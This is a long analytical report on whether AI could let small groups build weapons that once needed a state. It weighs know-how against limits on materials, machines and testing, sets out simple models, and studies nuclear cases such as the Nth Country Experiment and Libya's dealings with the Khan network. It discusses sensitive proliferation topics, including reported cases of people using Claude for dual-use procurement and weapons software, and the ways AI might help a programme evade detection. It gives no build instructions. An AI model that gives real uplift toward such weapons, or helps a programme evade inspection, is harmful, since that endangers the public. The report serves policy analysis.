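# Whether AI could let a small group build weapons that once needed a state, and how far physical supply limits it

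## What a weapons programme needs, and the two arguments about AI

Nuclear warheads, long-range ballistic missiles and modern combat aircraft have only ever come out of government programmes, which took thousands of engineers, rare materials, purpose-built factories and years of testing. Such work was expensive even for a rich country. The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, took 0.4% of US gross domestic product, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and armed groups that own long-range missiles have generally got them, or the parts for them, from a state. In this report, state-scale engineering means a project that has needed a government's money, workforce, factories and test sites.

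General-purpose AI models can now do part of what those engineers did. They write software, run calculations, explain technical literature and work on an engineering problem for hours without help. This raises the question of whether a small group, from a few people to a few hundred without a government's industry behind them, could use such models to build weapons that once required a state. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with AI than with the other means they already have, such as textbooks, search engines and hired specialists. A model that repeats a fact from a public manual gives no uplift, even if the fact is alarming.

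Analysts are roughly split on this question. Some argue that materials, machines and tests set the limit, so better advice changes little. Others argue that know-how has always been what was scarce, and that AI is about to make it easy to obtain. The two sides often have different weapons in mind, and different ideas of what a programme consists of.

### The inputs

In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Bajema and Zarka (2025) follow a weapons programme from research and development through acquisition and production to weaponisation and delivery. Each stage draws on the same few inputs.

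| Input | What it covers | What software can supply directly |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawings, calculations, simulations, computer code | Most of it |
| Tacit skill | Judgement and handwork that people learn by doing | Advice and fault-finding, but no practised hands |
| Materials | Metals, chemicals, explosives, nuclear fuel | Nothing, beyond help with finding and ordering them |
| Machines and parts | Machine tools, engines, sensors, electronics | Nothing, beyond better use of machines already in place |
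| Testing | Trials of components and of the whole weapon | Simulation and analysis of results |
| Money and organisation | Wages, purchases, management, division of labour | Savings on staff, and much of the paperwork |
| Secrecy | Keeping the work from police, inspectors and spies | Fewer people who have to know |

Design is mostly explicit knowledge, which people can pass on as text, drawings or code. Guidance software, which estimates where a flying vehicle is and steers it, is itself code, so a model that writes it well has produced the component. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and from other practitioners, and that written instructions do not fully convey. The philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term and observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Simić, Olarte Martinez and colleagues (2025) start from this remark in *Improving Tacit Knowledge Acquisition*.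 They point out that language models learn from language, and that much of what people can do, such as crocheting, is never put into language.

The border between the two kinds of knowledge can move. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a way to use language models to infer experts' unspoken knowledge from their decisions and explain it to novices. Experts are poor at explaining this knowledge themselves, so the method relies on records of their work. Such records are plentiful for ordinary machining, electronics and programming, but governments keep those for warhead assembly secret, so the border would probably move much further in the common trades than in the secret ones. Novices would still need practice to learn the manual skills, however good the written explanation.

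People have mostly acquired weapons skill from other people. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that war zones teach people how to use a weapon under real conditions and fit it into existing tactics, which they can't learn from downloaded material. Their example is Mexico, where cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to train on drones, but the rise in attacks came before those reports, so the training cannot explain it. As far as Kempkey and colleagues can tell, the knowledge spread in this way is still human skill and does not involve AI.

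Software helps least with materials and machines, though it can do the clerical work around them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to look for suppliers and draft tender papers for dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). A factory still had to make the goods, and someone had to be willing to sell them. Faster paperwork does not add suppliers, so where a material, part or machine has very few sources, its supply remains a chokepoint that governments can watch or cut.

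The saving listed in the table's entry on money and organisation is real. An engineering cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers and gave each a role, as a manager would. The cell already had its own hardware and expertise, so the saving was in salaries and recruitment.

A plotter who asks a human expert for help creates a witness, while one who asks a model may not, and Kempkey and colleagues count this among AI's main contributions to attack planning. Asking a model does not hide conspicuous buildings, however. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) point out that enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium takes a large plant or gives off detectable emissions, whereas a weapon's final assembly can take place in a small laboratory. To see how the balance between detection and evasion might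 shift, they subtract an index of detection capability from an index of evasion capability. They assume starting values of 50 for detection and 20 for evasion, a gap of −30 in the detectors' favour, then let evasion grow along an S-shaped curve while detection improves in jumps after each crisis. They offer the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. It reflects the fact that commercial AI improves continuously, while inspection agencies have tended to improve after something has gone wrong.

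### The argument that physical supply is the limit

This argument holds even if a model could answer every technical question correctly. A group would still need fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion) to make a nuclear weapon, or alloys and furnaces to make a jet engine. It would then have to build the weapon or engine and test whether it worked.

Bajema and Zarka reach a similar conclusion for the next five to ten years. They argue that AI acts directly on a weapons programme only where somebody has turned part of it into data, or where automated machines already do work that AI can improve. Biotechnology companies have turned pathogen genomes into data, but much of the rest of a programme is still physical material, specialised plant and human expertise. Even a group that acquires dangerous material faces further technical hurdles in delivering the weapon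 and keeping control of it. Bajema and Zarka call the result an evolution, and in the nuclear case they conclude that AI improves efficiency but not access. They also ask why anybody would choose this route, a question technical writers tend to skip, since more capability does not produce a weapon unless somebody intends to build one. Because there are few historical cases to count, the study relies on interviews, a survey of specialists and a workshop, and its findings should be read as careful expert opinion.

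The history of terrorism offers different reasons. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, argue that terrorists favour tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to get, and seldom experiment at the frontier of knowledge. They think chemical, biological and radiological attacks are rare largely because the weapons are hard to make and deploy. Al-Qa'ida spent significant resources on such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to show a serious operational capability. Kempkey and colleagues add that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without a surge in sophisticated attacks. They say attackers also need materials, testing and an organisation that can carry out a plan, and they call the lack of these the execution gap. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*,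 also expects no overnight transformation, and expects AI's effects to be in propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning.

Some of these reasons will hold up longer than others. Glazzard and colleagues rely partly on the mistakes that current models make and on the limited record of terrorists using them, and both can change within a year or two. Bajema and Zarka's premise about data has already weakened for software. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, September 2026) reported that the company's stronger general-purpose models wrote working guidance software for every kind of simulated task tested, at least at the easier settings. The point about materials is more durable, because improving a language model does not supply enriched uranium.

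### The argument that knowledge is the barrier

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, is one of the boldest statements of the opposing argument, that knowledge is the main barrier. It sorts weapons by what makes them expensive, and puts biological, chemical and cyber weapons in the group whose main expense is technical expertise. As AI takes over the expert's work, it argues, the price of these weapons will fall with the price of AI. Its main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had ample money but killed far fewer people than it intended. The essay concedes that nuclear weapons are different, because free advice would not lower the physical costs of enrichment and large-scale manufacturing.

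Allison and Herzog think language models may soon stand in for the skilled staff who design a bomb and hide the programme, and may guide less experienced people through steps that used to require an apprenticeship. This would not require a special weapons model. AI companies train their general models to master mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for that, and competence in weapons-related physics comes with those skills. Allison and Herzog also expect AI to be combined with 3D printing and computer-controlled machining, so that a programme could make more of its own parts in less conspicuous buildings.

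Allison and Herzog respond to Montgomery, who suggested in 2025 that states would struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. Earlier hardware slowed programmes down when it arrived in places with weak institutions and few people who understood it. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is already in everyday commercial use, so a state will have people who know how to work with it. They compare these people to Ukraine's hobby drone racers, who became the core of its military drone operations. This is a fair reply about adopting AI, but it applies less well to centrifuges. In their worst case, frontier systems rival whole weapon design teams within a few years, but that claim is about design. They are more tentative about fissile material, writing that AI and printing "may allow" the making of parts, and they agree that nuclear weapons have spread slowly in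 large part because the material is hard to acquire.

The argument is stronger for less exotic weapons. Fishman (2026) once led research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and now helps run a company that sells safety tools to AI firms. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, he points to programming, where AI made good engineers better but also let people who were not engineers build software. He thinks helping novices matters as much as any gain among experts. He worries most about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, because a group with modest aims does not need the best model. Hendrycks and colleagues have similar fears, and their proposal treats access to a machine expert as a weapons input in its own right. They want governments to track advanced AI chips and guard the files of the strongest models, much as governments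 already control fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

The point about manuals also has an answer. Kempkey and colleagues write that a manual cannot take follow-up questions, adapt to what the reader has to hand or work out why an attempt failed. A human mentor can do all of this, and so can a model. If that is right, decades of free manuals show only whether explicit knowledge was enough, not what would happen if something like a mentor became free as well.

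Anthropic's researchers take a position between the two arguments. They expect more groups to develop precise weapons as models make guidance engineering expertise less scarce, but they consider access to materials and manufacturing equipment an important constraint "for now". They did not measure uplift directly. Whether AI can help a group overcome a shortage of materials is, in their view, a critical question for future research.

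### Three models that give three answers

Much of the disagreement comes from arithmetic that neither side writes down. There are at least three simple ways to model AI's effect on a weapons programme, and the same AI can look negligible in one and alarming in another. The figures below are invented, except for a few judgements by Kempkey and colleagues.

Start with time. Suppose that a share s of a programme's working time goes on tasks that AI speeds up k times, while the rest takes as long as before. Total time then falls to

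(1 − s) + s/k

of what it was. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up 30% of the work a hundredfold, the total falls to 0.7 + 0.003 = 0.703, and the programme runs only about 1.4 times as fast: ten years become seven. If AI speeds up 80% of the work a hundredfold, the total falls to 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208, a gain of about 4.8 times, and ten years become a little over two. The quality of the AI hardly enters into it. With s at 0.3, a tenfold speed-up already gives a gain of 1.37 times, and an infinitely fast model would give 1.43. Almost everything depends on s, the share of the work that AI can reach.

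The formula assumes that tasks happen one after another and that AI does not speed up the slow, physical part. Either assumption can be wrong. If design takes two years and runs alongside a four-year effort to obtain machines, faster design does not bring the finishing date forward. But if better simulation lets engineers build ten trial versions instead of twenty, AI shortens the physical part too, and the formula understates the gain.

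The weakest-link model leaves out time and treats output as equal to whatever the scarcest input allows. While that input, the limiting factor, stays short, adding more of the others helps little. For example, if a workshop has enough staff to design and assemble 12 weapons a year, machines to make parts for 8, and materials for 2, it produces 2. It would still produce 2 if an AI multiplied the staff's capacity by ten. Most statements of the physical-limit argument rely on this model.

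The same weakest-link model can support the other argument if the starting numbers are different. If a group has enough materials for 30 weapons and enough machines for 8, but its staff can manage only 3, AI raises output from 3 to 8, where the machines become the limit. The model therefore does not by itself favour materials over knowledge. A writer who uses it has to show which input is scarcest for a particular weapon and group, and the answer can change as soon as AI relieves one shortage. The model is also too rigid where one input can make up for another. Better software can sometimes compensate for a poorer sensor, and a redesign can sometimes avoid a scarce part. Where AI finds such substitutions, knowledge does loosen a physical limit.

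The remaining model treats a project as a series of steps that must all succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose a group has a 30% chance of arriving at a workable design, a 5% chance of then obtaining the material, and a 20% chance of then building the weapon without failure or arrest. The product is 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.003, or three in a thousand. If AI raises the chance of a workable design to 90%, the product becomes 0.009, so the group is three times as likely to succeed even though the material is as hard to get as before.

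That effect is limited because no chance can exceed 100%. If a group already had an 80% chance of a workable design, perfect advice could raise that chance by at most a quarter, to 100%. If the group has no chance of obtaining material, its overall chance of success is zero whatever happens elsewhere, as in the weakest-link model. The chance and weakest-link models give different results when a limit is severe but not absolute.

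The expected number of weapons also depends on how many groups try to build them. Kempkey and colleagues write the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as attempt rate × success rate × severity. If ten groups try over some period in the invented example, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.003 = 0.03 without AI and 10 × 0.009 = 0.09 with it. If easier access to knowledge leads ten more equally able groups to try, the expected number rises to 0.18, six times the figure without AI. Newcomers may well be less able, and if their chance of success is only a third as high, the total is 0.12. Studying any single group would not reveal the increase from these extra attempts.

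Kempkey and colleagues rate the chance that these quantities will rise in words rather than numbers, using the scale that British intelligence analysts use for uncertainty. They judge it a realistic possibility that AI help with planning will raise the attempt and success rates in the near term, and unlikely that it will raise severity. They consider rises in both rates likely or probable as AI systems become able to act on their own, and a rise in severity a realistic possibility. These ratings describe how likely a quantity is to rise, not by how much, so a success rate that is "likely" to rise may rise very little.

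So the same AI can make a programme 1.4 times faster, leave its output unchanged, and triple a group's chance of success, because the models measure different things. A policymaker who hears that AI "makes little difference" should ask whether the speaker means speed, output or the chance of success.

### One device, a reliable weapon and mass production

The limiting factor may also depend on the goal. A group that wants one crude device, a military that wants a reliable weapon, and a country that wants thousands of them face different problems.

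A crude device has to work only once. Its makers can assemble it by hand, use whatever parts they can get, skip most of the testing and accept a large risk that it fails. Fishman argues that terrorists have an advantage over states because they have often been willing to use imprecise weapons against unprotected targets, so software too poor for an army may be good enough for them. This is in slight tension with Glazzard and colleagues' finding that terrorists value reliability, but an inaccurate weapon can still be reliable, and a group may tolerate a near miss more readily than a dud. Know-how could plausibly be the scarce input for a crude device made from ordinary goods, but for a crude nuclear device it is hard to see what could be scarcer than the fissile material.

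Making a weapon reliable is much harder. To show with 95% confidence that it works at least nine times in ten, its makers need 29 successful tests in a row, and for ninety-nine times in a hundred they need 299. Engineers can reduce the number of full tests by testing components separately and simulating what they can, and AI should help with both. But a full test uses up the weapon, so a group with material for only one cannot test it without losing it. Trials also make noise, need space and attract attention. Anthropic's researchers, whose own evaluations took place entirely in simulation, write that nothing substitutes for hardware testing of equipment that must function on a battlefield. Working out from a failed test what to change is a largely tacit skill, and a model that can go through the data with an engineer might save several rounds of testing.

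Design is only a small part of mass production. The producer also has to run machine tools daily, train workers, inspect the output and keep thousands of identical parts arriving on time. Any part with few makers becomes a chokepoint, and a smuggler who could supply enough for ten weapons would find it hard to hide the quantities needed for ten thousand. The weakest-link model fits mass production well, while the chance model suits a group that needs to succeed only once. Making a reliable weapon falls between these two cases. Its makers learn by building, testing and correcting, so the time model is the most useful here, with s set by how much of each round happens on a computer.

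### What evidence would tell the models apart

The useful evidence for the time model is how long engineering teams took to get from a first drawing to a working prototype before and after they adopted AI. If design time falls sharply but total time barely changes, s is small. If total time keeps falling as models improve, either s is larger than it looked or AI is also reducing the number of physical trials.

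The weakest-link model makes a sharper prediction, which some historical cases can test. Output should jump when a missing input arrives and stay flat when more of a plentiful one does. The relevant cases are groups or states that had a good design but no material, or machines but no experienced engineers, and later got what they lacked. A seizure of parts should cut production roughly in proportion if those parts were the limiting factor, and barely at all if the makers had other sources.

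The chance model requires data on how many groups tried, how far each got, and at which step it failed. Controlled trials can supply part of this by giving some novices an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how often each set completes a harmless task that resembles one step. Such a trial estimates the chance of completing that step, but it cannot estimate the chances for the other steps or the number of groups that will try. For the most destructive weapons, there are too few real cases for counts to be very informative. A decade without an attack would be likely whether the yearly chance was one in a thousand or three in a thousand.

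The hardest problem is that the same description of failure can support opposite conclusions. Glazzard and colleagues, for example, write that difficulties in manufacturing explain why chemical and biological attacks are rare, which both camps can accept. Manufacturing can fail because a group lacks equipment or because it uses its equipment badly. Advice does little in the first case but may rescue the group in the second. To tell which happened, an investigator needs to know what was in the workshop, who worked there, what went wrong, and whether a competent adviser could have fixed the problem with the materials available.

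## Nuclear weapons: a design without material, and parts without engineers

Two episodes show unusually clearly which input to a bomb was missing. In the 1960s three young American physicists designed an atomic bomb from public sources, but had no fissile material and no orders to build it. Between 1995 and 2003 Libya bought enrichment machines and bomb-making documents, but never enriched any uranium.

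### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1960 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts had begun to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state came next. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In spring 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two main US centres of bomb design, began the Nth Country Experiment to learn whether a country with modest resources could design a weapon without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group, has collected the records the government has released about it.

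Livermore began with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular job at the laboratory the next year. None of them had weapons experience. They could run calculations on the laboratory's computers but could read only unclassified material. The committee that oversaw them accepted only written messages, so that its members' reactions would not give anything away. Managers expected the work to take a year. It took three, though the physicists worked part-time and put in only about three person-years in total.

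They chose the harder of the two bomb types used in 1945, partly because they found the problem more appealing. Two scientists who reviewed the experiment said a real government might have cared more about quick results. The finished design was too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck, and it was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. Dobson and Selden learned how good it was only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, the veteran designer who compiled the project's report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The report's conclusions are still secret, so this verdict rests largely on Dobson's recollection, although a State Department notice from the time also called the design workable.

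The project ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test, and nobody made plutonium, machined a part or detonated anything. The physicists thought their design was credible without a live test, but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, which is much more powerful, without one. They assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories, explosives plants and fabrication shops. An appendix lists plutonium production as the main expense, at roughly $60 million for the plant and $10 million a year to run it, including wages for several hundred people.

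Those figures give a rough idea of how little of the work was design. If "several hundred" means 300, the plant would have used a hundred times as much labour in one year as the physicists spent on the whole design. An AI that did all the designing would have saved about 1% of their combined labour. It might have saved just as little calendar time, because a government could have built its reactor while the designers worked.

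If the three people in the experiment could produce a passable design from a 1960s library, AI would mainly save time for a group with equally good physicists. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. Livermore selected its staff strictly, and he placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A weaker group would probably gain more from AI, but it would still lack plutonium.

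Frank also questioned the popular postwar belief that the bomb had a secret which a spy could pass to another country on "a few pieces of paper". He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. Thirty-odd years later, Libya bought blueprints for a bomb.

### What Libya bought

Libya had wanted nuclear weapons since 1970. It had plenty of raw uranium, having imported more than 2,000 tonnes of ore concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981. But it had no way to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The usual machine for this is the gas centrifuge. A foreign expert helped Libyan technicians try to develop one from the early 1980s until 1992, but they never got it to work. The fullest public account is *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which sums up the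 investigation by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

Libya's later machines came from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had built a purchasing operation for his country's enrichment programme and then used it to sell abroad for profit. Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in 1984. Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that the Libyans turned him down because they felt they lacked the scientific and industrial capacity. They bought information from him around 1990, decided they had overpaid, and returned in 1995 to buy the machines.

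| What Libya acquired | What became of it by the end of 2003 |
|---|---|
| A uranium conversion plant in modules, 1986 | Partly assembled, never operated |
| 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type, and parts for 200 more, 1997 | One successful test of a single machine by October 2000; several linked groups begun, none complete |
| Two centrifuges of a newer type in 2000, then an order for 10,000 | Parts in bulk from December 2002, but no rotating parts, so no complete machines |
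| A precision machine workshop, 2001 | Intended to support the centrifuge programme, which never reached production |
| Documents on weapon design and manufacture, 2001 or 2002 | No sign of any work based on them |

The IAEA concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components of a weapon. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that Libya also never put uranium into the centrifuges. Inspectors were alarmed, however, that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, existed as electronic files that anybody could copy.

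On 4 October 2003 the BBC China, a German-flagged ship bound from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. US and Italian authorities removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts, the fourth shipment from a Malaysian factory that the AQ Khan network had taken over. In *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Daniel Salisbury explains that Western intelligence already had informants inside the network. The seized parts let American and British negotiators confront Libya without exposing those informants. Libya publicly renounced its programme that December.

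The seizure probably hastened a decision that Gaddafi was already close to making. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, writes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that Libya had offered to discuss the programme in the 1990s and had entered talks before the invasion of Iraq. American officials emphasised the seizure more than this timing seems to justify. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, thought it had played a "major, perhaps dispositive" part in Libya's decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*.

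### Missing parts or missing engineers

Libya may simply have run out of time before everything arrived. No one could have run the newer centrifuges without their rotating parts. A system for operating 1,000 centrifuges, another large piece of the plant, was still in South Africa when the authorities there found it. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that its delivery would have greatly accelerated the programme. The analyst David Albright told the Los Angeles Times in 2008 that when Gaddafi gave up, the network was also ready to provide expertise on the ground.

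*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) attributes Libya's failure mostly to the weakness of its state. Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s, which left nobody able to plan or review a complicated technical project. Libya trained too few scientists and hired foreigners to fill the gaps. Staff often failed to turn up, and the regime could not easily replace them. When equipment broke, nobody knew how to repair it, and technicians left other equipment in its packaging because they feared that the unsteady power supply would ruin it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the Soviet-built research reactor. When the programme ended, its head still thought he was five years from a weapon, which Braut-Hegghammer considers clearly unrealistic.

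The dates mostly support her. Libya had 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997 but took about three years to test one successfully. Missing parts do not explain that delay well, and they certainly do not explain the failed decade before 1992, though they do explain why Libya could not have had a large plant running by 2003. Libya was short of both parts and engineers, and the network had mostly dealt with the shortage of parts.

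Iran and North Korea bought less from Khan than Libya did and achieved far more. Iran received drawings and sample centrifuges in the late 1980s and has since developed at least ten models. North Korea is thought to have received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, and a visiting American scientist saw a hall with some 2,000 of them a decade later. Both countries also ran their own procurement networks and kept going for much longer than Libya, which makes the comparison less clean. Salisbury, in his article for RUSI, treats the value of Khan's help as an open question, and notes that some of Khan's goods were so poor that he had to send replacements. Still, Iran and North Korea's greater success is hard to explain without the engineers and institutions they had.

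Weak institutions do not always prevent success. Iraq's nuclear programme suffered from infighting and from scientists who hid bad news from Saddam Hussein, but it had begun to progress after a reorganisation and purchases from abroad. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it would most likely have produced weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. At a seminar summarised by VCDNP (2017), the Vienna centre that published Bajema and Zarka's study, she also argued that neither leader had made the bomb his top priority.

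A capable AI would have helped Libya with some of this. Repairing an instrument and protecting it from voltage swings are ordinary engineering problems, and an AI could have talked a technician through them. It might also have given Gaddafi a second opinion on his scientists' reports, although only on what they chose to write down. It could not have solved the problem of staff not coming to work. Judging by these three decades, the programme had no hope of succeeding without AI and would probably have progressed slowly with it, but Libya would still have needed the missing parts.

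### Whether the skill can be lost

The Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) gave the best-known account of why blueprints are not enough in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that bomb-making relies on tacit knowledge, which exists only in the people who have it. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". The textbooks would survive, but a later programme would have to relearn much of the craft, which would be more like reinvention than copying.

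*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the evidence for newspaper readers. The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the material to be the hard part and the bomb to be easy. One of them, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task was too simple. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project.

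Both countries in these examples also had to build an industry to make the material, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in the Soviet case, so missing skill cannot explain all of the delay. Better evidence comes from Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for a CIA journal. When the United States opened Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests still failed, partly because they were trying novel designs. One test did not knock over the tower that held the device. Dennis also cites press reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two weapons. He thinks this hardly sped up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a weapon. If the reports are right, this is close to an ideal test of how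 much skill matters, because Pakistan had a design and material but lacked experienced people.

The Nth Country Experiment is only limited evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Its physicists had no weapons experience, but they stopped at a paper design, and most of the handwork comes later. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device "reasonably quickly", and say that South Africa to some extent did so. Their argument is therefore much stronger for an arsenal of reliable weapons than for a single crude one.

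Dennis accepts most of this argument but thinks that missing skill only delays a programme. A programme without it fails more often in its early stages and costs more, which gives other governments time to act. He adds that equipment can replace skill. When biologists first learned to copy DNA, each laboratory depended on one especially skilled technician, but now laboratories buy a machine. Something similar may have happened with enrichment. In a 2014 article, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp reviewed centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic machine of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials. Libya, at least in the 1980s, does not fit this conclusion well, though Kemp's wording allows for exceptions.

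In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) extends the idea of uninvention to consider how disarmament could be made hard to reverse. He treats the loss of skill as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions. AI may make disarmament easier to reverse if it preserves or recreates what retired designers knew.

How far AI could replace weapon designers' tacit knowledge depends on an ambiguity in the definition. MacKenzie and Spinardi define tacit knowledge as knowledge that has not been "and perhaps cannot" be formulated explicitly, as Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* words it. AI could seriously weaken the barrier where people simply haven't written the knowledge down, because a model may be able to work it out from physics or related trades. It is less likely to do so where nobody can write the knowledge down.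 According to Dennis, between 10% and 30% of US nuclear tests served to confirm that the simulation codes predicted explosions accurately, and the national laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a designer with sound judgement. A model can write a simulation in far less time, but a group that has never tested anything has no results of its own to check it against. This would matter more to a state that wants a dependable warhead than to a group that would settle for a crude one.

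### Why fissile material is the standard chokepoint

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, however clever its design. Ore is fairly easy to get, as Libya's purchases show. Turning it into weapons material takes industrial plants that few organisations own and that governments can monitor. The IAEA's inspectors visit declared sites, seal containers, install cameras and compare the operators' records with what they find. Intelligence agencies use satellites and other means to look for undeclared sites.

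Inspectors also concentrate on the material because final assembly is much easier to hide. Allison and Herzog therefore treat material as both a constraint and a warning sign, and a government that controls it does not have to find where a weapon is being designed. The National Security Archive agrees that design information deserves protection, but still regards access to material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

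Kemp's findings weaken part of this case. If most states can make their own basic centrifuges, export controls on the machines are a weaker barrier than they seem, and MIT News reported his finding that existing policies would not have stopped the historical centrifuge programmes. He also says that a secret centrifuge plant is enormously difficult to detect, and suggests that policy should return to why states want weapons. A weapon still requires the material, but a determined government may be able to produce it without outsiders being able to stop the supply or, perhaps, detect the plant.

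### AI and the visibility of a programme

Allison and Herzog argue that AI could make a secret nuclear programme harder to detect. The programme could need fewer specialists, order less from abroad because it makes more of its own parts, and use simulation in place of some tests that outsiders might notice. Each change would remove a clue, though none would hide a nuclear plant on its own.

AI can also help detect secret nuclear weapons work. Software already helps analysts search satellite images and spot suspicious purchases in trade and shipping records, and the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Allison and Herzog doubt that institutions will adopt such tools quickly. Inspectors mostly missed Iraq's large secret programme until 1991, and they gained broader powers only after its discovery. The European Leadership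 Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* similarly criticises governments for again sidelining new detection methods at a 2025 preparatory meeting for the main nuclear treaty.

Allison and Herzog extend the index described earlier, in which detection starts 30 points ahead of evasion. They assume that a state somewhere in the world begins a covert attempt every 20 years on average. In their model, the chance of detecting an attempt falls steeply once evasion overtakes detection, to a minimum of 10%. They then vary how fast evasion improves and how much governments invest in detection. The table gives the resulting chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

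| Evasion capability initially doubles every | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early detection upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, and more states try when evasion is well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% |

Most of these figures depend on how many of the ten years evasion is ahead of detection. At the slowest pace, evasion overtakes detection after about 6.3 years, which leaves 3.7. Multiplying 3.7 years by 0.05 attempts a year and a 90% chance of escape gives the published result of 0.17 expected undetected attempts, or a 16% chance of at least one. At the fastest pace, evasion overtakes detection after about a year, and the same calculation gives 0.40. Large upgrades work well in the slow case because they keep detection ahead for the whole decade, but in the fast case they delay evasion's lead by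 only a few months.

The alarming row therefore depends on whether evasion could double every seven months. Allison and Herzog take that pace from improvements in AI models. Their slowest scenario assumes that models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, which the best models have already passed in mathematics and programming. But better models do not shrink centrifuge halls or reduce the heat from reactors at the same rate. A programme's visibility depends on its buildings, energy use, purchases and staff, and AI affects these unevenly.

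Allison and Herzog allow for physical limits by capping the evasion index at 120. Detection never rises above 59 with ordinary upgrades or 82 with large ones, so evasion can exceed it long before reaching the cap. If limits on material and plant kept evasion below 50, the same equations would give almost no risk. The argument over physical limits is therefore also an argument over where to set the cap, and no data settle it. The model also leaves out whether an undetected programme works. Libya's first centrifuge effort went on for about a decade without producing a working machine.

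People can expose a weapons programme, as can emissions from its plant. Informants helped to expose the Khan network, and suppliers, shippers and middlemen can also reveal what they know. AI may reduce the number of engineers who know about a programme, but a buyer of specialised parts still has to deal with someone who could reveal the purchase.

### A state or a small group

Allison and Herzog derive their attempt rate for governments from about ten technologically advanced states, each with a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year. They compare it with the covert programmes discovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. A state can also build a legal civilian nuclear industry and decide about weapons later. For a government that already has engineers and territory, a smaller footprint could make a secret programme seem worth the risk. A weaker state with money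 might gain more in skill, but only if it could organise the work.

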